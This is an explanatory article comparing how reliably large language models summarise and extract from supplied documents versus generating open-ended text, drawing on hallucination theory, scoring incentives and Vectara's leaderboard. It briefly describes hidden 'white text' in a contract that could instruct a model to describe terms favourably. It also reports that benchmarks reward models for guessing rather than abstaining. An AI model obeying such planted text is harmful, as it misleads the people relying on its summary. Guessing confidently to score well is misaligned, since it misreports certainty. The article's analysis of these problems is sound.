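# Which uses of large language models are dependable: summarising and extracting from documents compared with open-ended generation

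## The rule that models are better at condensing text than creating it

Businesses use large language models to shorten reports, pull amounts out of invoices, answer questions and draft documents, and the models make mistakes at all of these jobs. A common rule of thumb for which uses are dependable comes from a January 2025 blog post by the web developer Laurie Voss, *What I've learned about writing AI apps so far*. If a job turns a large text into a smaller one, Voss wrote, a model will probably be "great at it". If the output is about as long as the input, the results are likely to be "so-so". If the job needs more text than the user put in, "forget about it".

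Voss was advising people who build software on top of language models, and the rest of his advice fits the rule. He told them to give the model the data it needs rather than rely on its training, let it correct its own work, use ordinary code wherever that is enough, and stop trying to replace people, especially doctors and lawyers. He expected some readers to see the phrase "text into less text" as a retreat. He answered that this is still an enormous market with clear limits, so a product in it does not depend on models suddenly becoming much better.

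Later that year, in the conference talk *Effective agent design patterns in production*, Voss (2025) gave the examples of interpreting a contract, processing an invoice, applying regulations and summarising documents. He had in mind outputs such as a calendar event, a decision or an answer to a question. He also told the audience that they would get nothing useful from a model by just asking it questions, unless their product was extremely generic. Voss has a stake in this, since his employer, LlamaIndex, sells software that prepares companies' documents for language models.

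The rule has support from people without that stake. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted it within a day and called it excellent advice, adding that he tries to put in far more text than comes out, for code as well as prose. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives judges in England and Wales similar advice. A digest by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, lists summarising large volumes of text and routine administration among the recommended uses, and warns that current systems are unreliable for deeper legal research or analysis. Even the recommended uses require verification, a condition that UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) includes in brackets after "summarisation".

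### Training and the prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the more likely ones and adds it to the text. Appleton gives the example "Rubber ducks are…" in *Squish Meets Structure*. A model will probably continue with "yellow", or with something about small toys for the bath, because its training makes those continuations likely. It answers questions the same way, and the likely continuation is often the right answer because much of the text on the internet is accurate.

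The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts a vast collection of text well. Further training then favours helpful answers. Typing into a chat does not change those numbers, though the company running the model may log the conversation. Willison finds that users are often confused about this. The user's text goes into the context, which Willison defines as every message and reply in the current conversation. A new conversation starts with an empty context. The prompt is the user's part of the context, including the instructions and any documents that go with them.

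A model can therefore get a fact from its prompt or from its training text. It can copy a date that is in the prompt, but a date that was only in the training text remains as a slight influence on billions of numbers, with no record of its source or whether it is still correct. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, adds that training aims at coherent, fitting text rather than accurate text, and that models absorb errors and fiction too. Training also favours older facts over recent ones. In an earlier conversation on Learn With Jason, a programming show, Voss pointed out that a model has been trained on far more code written the old way than the new, so the programmer has to show it the new material. When the answer is in neither the prompt nor the training text, the model can still produce a plausible one because of how developers train and test it.

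### One contract, five jobs

Suppose a company gives a model a 30-page supplier contract. Asking for a one-page version is *summarisation*, which means producing a shorter text that keeps the main content. Asking for the renewal date is *information extraction*, which means pulling named items such as dates and amounts out of a text and putting them into fixed fields. The *schema* lists the fields, with their types and allowed values. Here it might have a single field that accepts either a calendar date or "not stated".

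*Normalisation* rewrites varied wordings into one standard form. This contract might make invoices "payable within thirty days of receipt" while another supplier's uses "30 days after we get the bill", and the accounts department wants the same code for both. The job takes some judgement, because "thirty days from the end of the month of receipt" looks almost identical but needs a different code.

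Producing the summary, the date and the code are all *grounded tasks*, meaning that a careful reader could derive the correct output from the text supplied with the request. Such tasks have their own hazard, which UK Human Rights Blog calls "white text", or words hidden in a document so that the computer reads them and the human does not. A supplier could in principle hide an instruction to describe the terms as favourable.

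Now the company asks what the law requires before such a contract can renew automatically, but attaches no statute. This is a *closed-book question*, one the model must answer from its training, without documents or search. Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI* quotes a warning to judges that the models' "view" of the law is often based heavily on American and historic law, and that they have invented cases. If the company pastes the statute into the prompt, the same question becomes a grounded task.

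Last, the company wants a strategy for negotiating the next contract. This is *open-ended generation*, where the content is not in the supplied material and many different outputs could be acceptable. Real requests often combine these tasks. To write a strategy memo, the model will take current prices from the contract, draw on its training for how suppliers usually behave, and recommend something that no document contains.

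### What counts as an error

*Hallucination* is the usual name for a statement that a model presents as fact but that is unsupported either by the supplied text or by the world. The two tests are *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the supplied text whether or not that text is true, and *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. If a typing error in a contract gives the supplier's founding year as 1897 instead of 1987, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, and one that gives the correct year is unfaithful.

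Researchers also divide unfaithful statements into contradictions of the source, which they call intrinsic hallucinations, and additions to it, which they call extrinsic. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that contradicts its source by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Its example of an addition is a summary of an article about Paris that includes a new claim that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Contradictions are often easier to catch because a checker only has to compare two texts, while checking an addition may require outside knowledge. Additions can also be accurate, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out. If a model summarising a contract adds the supplier's correct head-office address, the addition is true but cannot be confirmed from the contract.

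Test designers disagree about whether that address counts as an error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping sets of terms and concludes that researchers are still working out their categories. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark, or standard test, measures. It adopts the view that hallucination means departing from the evidence the model was supposed to use, and that factuality is a separate matter that needs an outside authority to settle. Two published "hallucination rates" can therefore measure different things.

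A count of false or unsupported statements also misses *omission*, which is leaving out something in the source that the reader needed. Suppose the contract renews itself for a year unless the company gives ninety days' notice. A summary without that clause can be right in every sentence and still cost the company a year's fees. *Abstention*, which is declining to answer or reporting that the information is missing, can look like failure but be the correct result. If the contract has no renewal date, the right entry is "not stated", and inventing a plausible date is about the worst thing the model could do.

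A simple program can compare an extracted date with the right one, but grading a summary takes a reader who knows the source, which is slow over thousands of summaries. Researchers therefore often use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another model's output, so the reported rate also reflects the judge's mistakes.

### Length, source and checking

Voss's rule sorts jobs by how long the output is relative to the input. But relative length tends to correlate with two other properties: whether the user supplies a source that contains the answer, and how easily someone can check the result. The contract jobs, along with a German translation added as a case of equal length, show how these three properties can vary separately.

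| Job | Output compared with the text supplied | Is the answer in that text? | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | Much shorter | Yes | Trace each claim to a clause; finding omissions means reading all 30 pages |
| Renewal date | Much shorter | Yes | Look up one clause |
| Payment code | Shorter | Yes, if the list of codes is there too | Compare the clause with the list |
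| German translation | About equal | Yes | A bilingual reader goes through it line by line |
| What the law requires, from memory | Shorter or longer than the question | No | Find the law and read it |
| Three-page negotiating strategy | Much shorter | Only in part | Expert judgement; there is no answer key |

Classifying tasks by length alone gives some odd results. The three-page strategy would count as a summary because it is a tenth of the length of the contract, and answering a forty-word legal question with "six months" would count as condensing too. Voss can hardly have meant that, and his advice to supply the data suggests that having a source was a large part of his reasoning. His list of good outputs still includes "a decision", which is very short and can be very hard to check. The judicial guidance, in UK Human Rights Blog's account, describes AI as a poor way to find new information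 that the judge cannot verify, so its test is verification rather than length.

The rule has held up least well for tasks where the output is about as long as the input. Charles (2026), on a personal blog, sorts jobs into expanding, shrinking and translating text, and counts programming as translation from English into code. He argues that models translate about equally well between any two languages, and that the best of them crossed a threshold in late 2025. That is one programmer's opinion, but a very large translation has since gone well. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The new version added more than a million lines, and the main work took 11 days. Willison recounts that Sumner trusted the code because of adversarial review and a test suite with a million assertions, which are small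 automated checks on the program's behaviour. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the new version since June, and by Sumner's account "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, so he is not neutral, though a broken runtime in a widely used product would have been hard to hide.

The Bun rewrite had both a complete source and an automatic check, so it is evidence against length as the deciding property but doesn't show which of the other two matters more. Some people discount the result because the old program served as an answer key. The software entrepreneur Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks they underrate it, and that anyone who can build a verification system and give proper direction can get highly complex software out of AI. A smaller case gives his view some support. Graham Dumpleton had an AI assistant write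 every line of wrapture, a new library for testing and tracing Python programs, with no old version to translate and with his own long experience as the check. The library was only a few weeks old when Willison described it, so it is only a promising start. Voss himself wrote in September 2026 that the cost of writing code had "collapsed", which is hard to reconcile with "forget about it", although he was talking about cost rather than accuracy.

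Code may be a special case. Willison (2026) links to a *New York Times Magazine* article in which developers tell Clive Thompson that programming has a unique quality that lets them keep a hallucinating model in check. Code can be run against a test suite, unlike a negotiating strategy, for example. Supplying a source can reduce the number of errors a model makes, while checking reduces the number that remain, provided that somebody does it. Experiments can separate the properties, for instance by asking the same question with and without the document, or by requesting outputs of different lengths from the same source. Determining which property matters most will take that kind of evidence and results from real work.

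### What a rate counts

Any such comparison depends on the *unit of error*, meaning what the rate counts: wrong fields, wrong claims, wrong answers, or documents with at least one error. If 10 summaries contain 20 claims each, and exactly one claim in each summary is wrong, the error rate is 5% when counted by claim (10 of 200) and 100% when counted by summary. A vendor and a critic could therefore report very different rates for the same summaries, both accurately.

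The share of claims that are wrong does not determine the share of summaries that contain an error. If ten summaries make 20 claims each and all ten wrong claims are in one summary, 5% of claims are wrong but only 10% of summaries are affected. If each claim instead has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 20-claim summary contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For a claim error rate *p* and *n* claims per document, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the same formula applies to fields in extraction. With twelve fields per document and independent errors, a system that gets 1% of fields wrong performs about as well as one that gets 11% of documents wrong, although the first figure sounds far better. Real errors often cluster, because one badly scanned page can spoil several fields, and then fewer documents are affected than the formula predicts.

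Error rates also depend on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a model is asked 100 closed-book questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30. Its error rate is 10% of the questions, or 14% of the answers it gave. A second model that answers every question might get 75 right and 25 wrong, giving more correct answers than the first but also two and a half times as many wrong ones. To choose between them, the company with the supplier contract would have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

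## Why supplying the source should reduce errors, and what theory leaves out

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and one at Georgia Tech try to explain mathematically why language models make things up (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They then argue that later training fails to remove these errors because developers care about tests that reward guessing. They support the first argument with theorems, and the second with a very simple theorem and a claim about how AI companies behave.

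### Recognising valid text and producing it

Kalai and colleagues start with a yes-or-no question: is this text a valid output? They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above a cut-off, the model's verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". They prove that a model's error rate when it writes depends on its error rate on this test:

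err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong on the is-it-valid test.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the text it is learning to imitate that does.

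Mira Tolland, an invented person, was born on 4 May, but her birthday was not in the model's training data. There is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. That label is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for 4 May. Since valid items make up half the test, err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

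Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" whenever anyone asks about Mira. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because δ rises to 1 when all of the model's output is a reply that would not appear in the text it imitates. A model can therefore avoid the bound by being badly calibrated in this sense.

The first stage of training, however, tends to make a model calibrated. A calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and a calibrated model's probabilities match the text in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were not zero, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling some probabilities up or down, so ordinary training tends to remove the gap. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the first stage and worse calibration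 after later training. The bound is therefore strongest for a *base model*, one that has been through only the first stage, and people seldom use one directly.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models rarely misspell words, but they do invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, while a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page published with the paper, compares this to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph.

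Kalai and Vempala first argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind depends on how many facts appear exactly once in training. Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements: four about Ana, four about Ben, one about Cleo and one about Dov. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. (As a share of people, it would be 50%.) The model may well have memorised Cleo's and Dov's birthdays, but the singleton rate indicates how much is missing from the training text. Since two in ten statements were about someone mentioned only once, roughly two in ten of the next statements will probably be about someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate for unseen events in general. A calibrated model will give dates for those new people as often as further text would, and nearly all of the dates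 will be wrong.

The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. With only ten statements the third term is about 15, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same 20% singleton rate, it guarantees an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%, so the estimate is tight. It covers all the birthday questions that the text tends to raise, including easy ones about Ana.

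The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Real training text contains mistakes, which should make errors more common. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, that later experiments by others largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. They contrast birthdays mentioned only in a single obituary with country capitals, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. They also note that invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned many times and so should have a low singleton rate. They suspect that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. This is compatible with the theorem, which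 sets a minimum error rate but no maximum.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about Mira. But Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

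Their remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t). Declining earns zero, so answering pays only if

q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t.

A penalty of 1 point therefore makes the break-even confidence 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75% and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, an error that the 2026 version corrects.) A company can use the same calculation to work out a threshold from its own costs. If a wrong renewal date costs nine times as much as a right one is worth, the company should want an answer only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

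OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns below show OpenAI's published percentages with the penalties applied.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
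| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. Even so, the newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. If a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gains, it would have scored lower than a model that declined every question.

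The 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. On ordinary SimpleQA, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the change. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. They also tried writing the scoring rule into the question. The models then abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the double-checking, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

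This is good evidence that accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that such scores are the main reason hallucination persists, because showing that would require knowing how companies choose what to release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on how the field designs its tests.

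### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof numbers all the models and all the possible questions, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a variation makes every model wrong infinitely often. More training data or better prompts would not change this.

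The proof is sound, but it concerns a set of truths constructed to defeat the models. It gives no reason to think that facts about birthdays or supplier contracts would defeat them too. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. That shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but few people expected one to. Their definition also counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, although they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

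Kalai and colleagues use that concession to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI says more flatly that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

But abstaining reduces coverage, meaning the questions a system actually answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes a case where this is unavoidable. For any formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computer program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves, "no" to every statement it refutes, and always stop with some answer. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that do have answers. Imamura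 stresses that this is a worst case and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. In practice, abstaining can reduce coverage a lot, since *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that several models declined about half its questions.

A model that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong. It can avoid this if it is allowed to decline, but then it is less useful. These proofs don't show whether developers can, in practice, get a broadly useful model to decline at the right moments. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions and still answered a quarter of all the questions incorrectly.

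Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, suggest that avoiding errors requires giving up even more. They use "innovation" for the probability that a model produces a statement that was not in its training data, and prove that a model which innovates will almost certainly hallucinate too, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not by itself solve the problem. However, their framework has no prompts, and it assumes that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. Almost every sentence in a summary of a new contract is new, so the result taken literally would rule out reliable summaries, but having the contract in the prompt provides a very good way to distinguish true new statements from false ones.

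### What changes when the document is in the prompt

None of these theorems directly compares tasks with and without a source, so the case for supplying one is an inference from them. Suppose the user pastes in Mira Tolland's birth certificate and asks for her birthday. The model no longer needs to have seen this arbitrary fact in training. It only has to find the date in the document and copy it, a pattern that appears in its training text in many forms, much like spelling. It can easily tell 4 May from the other 364 dates, so err_iiv drops to nearly zero and the guaranteed minimum of errors disappears. Xu and colleagues likewise accept that their general theorem does not apply when a model gets outside knowledge, for instance from a database.

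A model can still make errors when the guaranteed minimum is zero, because supplying the source helps only as far as the model can use it. Kalai and colleagues give an example from the language models of the 1980s and 1990s, many of which chose each word by looking only at the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of…" from "He lost it and was completely out of…", so it will be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", although the first word of the prompt shows which is right. Modern models can use the whole prompt, but DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024, repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It handles text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

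Grounded tasks also tend to have fewer acceptable outputs. A renewal date is right or wrong, and if the schema allows only a date or "not stated", ordinary software can reject anything else. This does not make the model any better at reading, and the theory gives no general advantage to tasks with few right answers, since an open-ended task such as writing a negotiating strategy has many acceptable answers. Narrow tasks benefit more from having short outputs. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains even one falsehood. That standard gets harder to meet as the answer gets longer, including when the answer is a summary.

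The most practical advantage may be that a reader can trace each claim to a passage, which catches errors but does not prevent them. The source also makes it easier to judge whether a model was right not to answer. If the model gives no renewal date for a contract, a reader can confirm that the contract has none. Without a source, a reader can hardly confirm that the model lacks the information.

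Giving a model documents does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer. Similarly, if every document in an extraction test has a value for every field, training a model to do well on that test would never reward it for writing "not stated".

### Errors outside the theory

Theorems about missing knowledge do not predict how often a model will misread a document it has been given. The model might read "thirty days from the end of the month of receipt" as plain thirty-day terms, attach the right amount to the wrong party, or miss the word "not". Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models that fit their task poorly, but give no way to calculate an error rate for real contracts.

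Omission and wrong emphasis fit the theory even less well. When the paper applies its theorem to hallucination, an error is a text containing a falsehood, so a summary that leaves out the ninety-day notice clause counts as valid, as does one that spends four paragraphs on delivery addresses and half a line on liability. In principle the theorem works for any definition of error, so bad omissions could be included. But it also assumes that the training text contains no errors, and we can't assume that every summary in that text includes what its readers needed. The paper acknowledges that its categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore how serious a mistake is, and that some questions are ambiguous in ways the prompt does not reveal.

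Supplying a source improves factuality only if the source is right. The better a model is at following documents, the more reliably it will repeat a mistake in them, such as the contract's wrong founding year.

Models can also answer from what they learned in training instead of from the document. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, illustrate this with a document about "Paris 2024" and a model that is still inclined to answer "Tokyo". They tried raising the probability of words that appear in the source. This often made summaries more faithful, but it did poorly on questions whose documents deliberately conflicted with the model's training. On those questions, the accuracy of one model, Llama2-13B, ranged from 1.5% to 74% depending on the method used to choose its words, and the new technique reached only 26%. The models tested are small and old, so the figures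 are no guide to how current ones perform, but they do show that a model can answer wrongly even when the right answer is in the prompt. In a contract, this is most likely to happen with an unusual clause, such as a notice period of ninety days where most suppliers ask for thirty, and unusual clauses are often the reason for reading the contract.

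## Benchmarks of summarisation: how often summaries add unsupported claims

Voss's rule should hold for summarising, since the model has the source in its prompt. Models still add unsupported claims, and the best-known test of how often they do so is a leaderboard that the software company Vectara has run since 2023. In August 2025 the leading models on it had error rates of about 1%. In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder test, on which many of the strongest models of the time had error rates above 10%.

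Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells the program that grades the summaries and another that corrects hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of its announcement of the harder test. Its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard. But Vectara employees also co-wrote two of the studies that show the grading program's weaknesses.

### How Vectara's leaderboard works

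Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise, factual summary. Under the current instructions, the model must use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. It must also keep the tone and stay under 20% of the original length. If the passage is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply with a set sentence saying it cannot summarise the text.

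A second program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article. HHEM is built only to detect text that its source does not support. It gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and publishes the percentage of each model's summaries that do. Each of these summaries counts once, whether it contains one invented date or an invented paragraph.

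Refusals do not count as errors, so a model could lower its error rate by declining to summarise difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the best models on the new test leaves out any that summarised fewer than 95% of the articles.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the page that accompanied the original test, explains that the test uses summarisation because a summary can be checked against its source. With an ordinary question, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, and a detector able to judge any answer without a source would have to be about as capable as the models it was grading. Vectara also calls the hallucination rate in summaries a good guide to how truthful a model is overall. That is harder to accept, because a model can copy accurately from a page and still make up facts, such as a person's birthday, when it has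 no source.

### From 1% to more than 10%

The original test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of them had no more than about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means having software find relevant documents and put them in the prompt.) Most models wrote summaries averaging 60 to 100 words, so they can hardly have condensed the shortest documents. By August 2025 the share of summaries with unsupported claims was down to 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 1.5% for GPT-4o. So many models scored near the top that Vectara decided the test no longer distinguished between them.

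The new set has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. They range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co. Vectara classes about half of the articles as highly complex. It gives a personal account of panic attacks as an example of an easy text, and a manual explaining which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up as an example of a hard one.

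Several models took both tests:

| Model | Original test, August 2025 | Average summary on the original test | New test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 78 words | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | 82 words | Over 10% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1.4% | 96 words | Over 10% (effort not stated) |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 101 words | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 words | Over 10% |

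These are launch results for models that are now at least a year old, and Vectara has since added newer ones. They still show how much a model's rate can depend on the test. GPT-5's rate rose at least sevenfold between the two tests, assuming Vectara used the same reasoning effort in both, while Flash-Lite's barely changed.

Harder documents may not explain the whole rise, because Vectara also changed the instructions and the detector. The original board used HHEM-2.1, and DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 for the new one. Comparisons within the new test are better evidence of the effect of harder documents, since every summary had the same instructions and detector. In that test, Vectara found consistently higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with length. The detector could account for some of this, as it may also do worse on long and technical text. Even so,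 the new test is the better guide for a company summarising 30-page supplier contracts, because those documents are much more like a chip manual than a 217-word news story.

### Why small models can beat large ones

Flash-Lite, a cheap model designed for speed, ranked first on the new leaderboard when it launched. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released and which Vectara credited with "top of the line" reasoning, had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. This seems surprising, since a better model should read better.

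The smallest models do badly, but above a certain size other things seem to matter more. On the original test, the Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had a rate of 20.7%, and the 3-billion version had 7.9%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models fell from 25.2% at half a billion parameters to 2.8% at 7 billion, then rose to 4.3% at 72 billion.

One reason models' rates differ is length, since a longer summary has more chances to include an unsupported claim. On the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 had a rate of 4.2% and Flash-Lite 2.9%, but Opus's summaries averaged 107 words and Flash-Lite's 78. Per hundred words, the rates are nearly equal, at 3.9% and 3.7%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3% with summaries averaging 77 words.

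DeepSeek-R1 is a *reasoning model*, one that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and Vectara noted that several such models exceeded 10% on the new test. These steps may lead a model to conclusions the passage doesn't state, and Vectara's instructions forbid inference. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly found that when small reasoning models answered questions from supplied documents, their steps or answers often contradicted the text or went beyond it.

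Reasoning seems to affect the faithfulness of summaries less than Vectara's ranking suggests. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), reasoning models wrote more complete and more concise summaries than ordinary models of similar size, but no more faithful ones. The thinking version of one large Qwen3 model scored 93.9% for faithfulness and the ordinary version 95.3%, a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 10 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite in Vectara's ranking. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) used two automated scorers to compare GPT-4.1's summaries under plain and step-by-step instructions. Across eight datasets, step-by-step instructions lowered the average score from 72 to 61 on one scorer but only from 34 to 33 on the other, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the scorer.

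On Vectara's original leaderboard, GPT-5's hallucination rate fell from 4.9% with minimal reasoning to 1.4% with high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with its thinking mode on or off. Reasoning probably hurts some models on some documents, but these results don't justify choosing a small model for summaries on the assumption that reasoning generally makes summaries less faithful.

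Large models also contain more factual information, and they may add true details that the source lacks, which Vectara's rules forbid. Readers can judge whether those details make a summary worse.

### Testing the detector

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people check how ten models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised passages from Vectara's original leaderboard. To avoid spending the readers' time on obvious errors, they kept the passages on which five popular hallucination detectors disagreed most. Some of these passages could easily mislead a model, such as one that mixes details about two unrelated people in the same profession. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect phrases in 660 summaries and explained each mark.

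The annotators used three labels for the phrases they marked. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something false that is not in it. A *benign* one is absent from the passage but supported by common knowledge or logic, so a reader would accept or even welcome it. A *questionable* one could be classed as either. Even specialists, working alone, sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict, and their agreement improved greatly only after they discussed their disagreements.

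Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank among the ten models depended on which labels were counted. It came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with 49% of its summaries affected, but joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too, with 84% affected. A company that wants background added would prefer the first ranking, and one that needs every statement to come from the file would prefer the second. The labels are only weak evidence that big models do worse because they know more, since Bao and colleagues mostly chose the smaller model in each family. In the only direct comparison of sizes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did better than the 8-billion one on every measure.

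The detectors did very badly. Bao and colleagues scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes, so a coin toss would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of twelve, scored 58%. Vectara's announcement of HHEM 2.1, the detector behind the original board, says that it outperforms GPT-4. On FaithBench it did, but only by 56% to 53%.

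These scores are low partly because the test cases were chosen for disagreement among detectors, so some detectors were bound to score badly. Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets. The free version of HHEM-2.1 averaged 66% when judging whole summaries, and GPT-4o averaged 77% with the better of two prompts. Detectors at this level are useful for comparing large batches of summaries but much too unreliable to confirm that any single summary is faithful.

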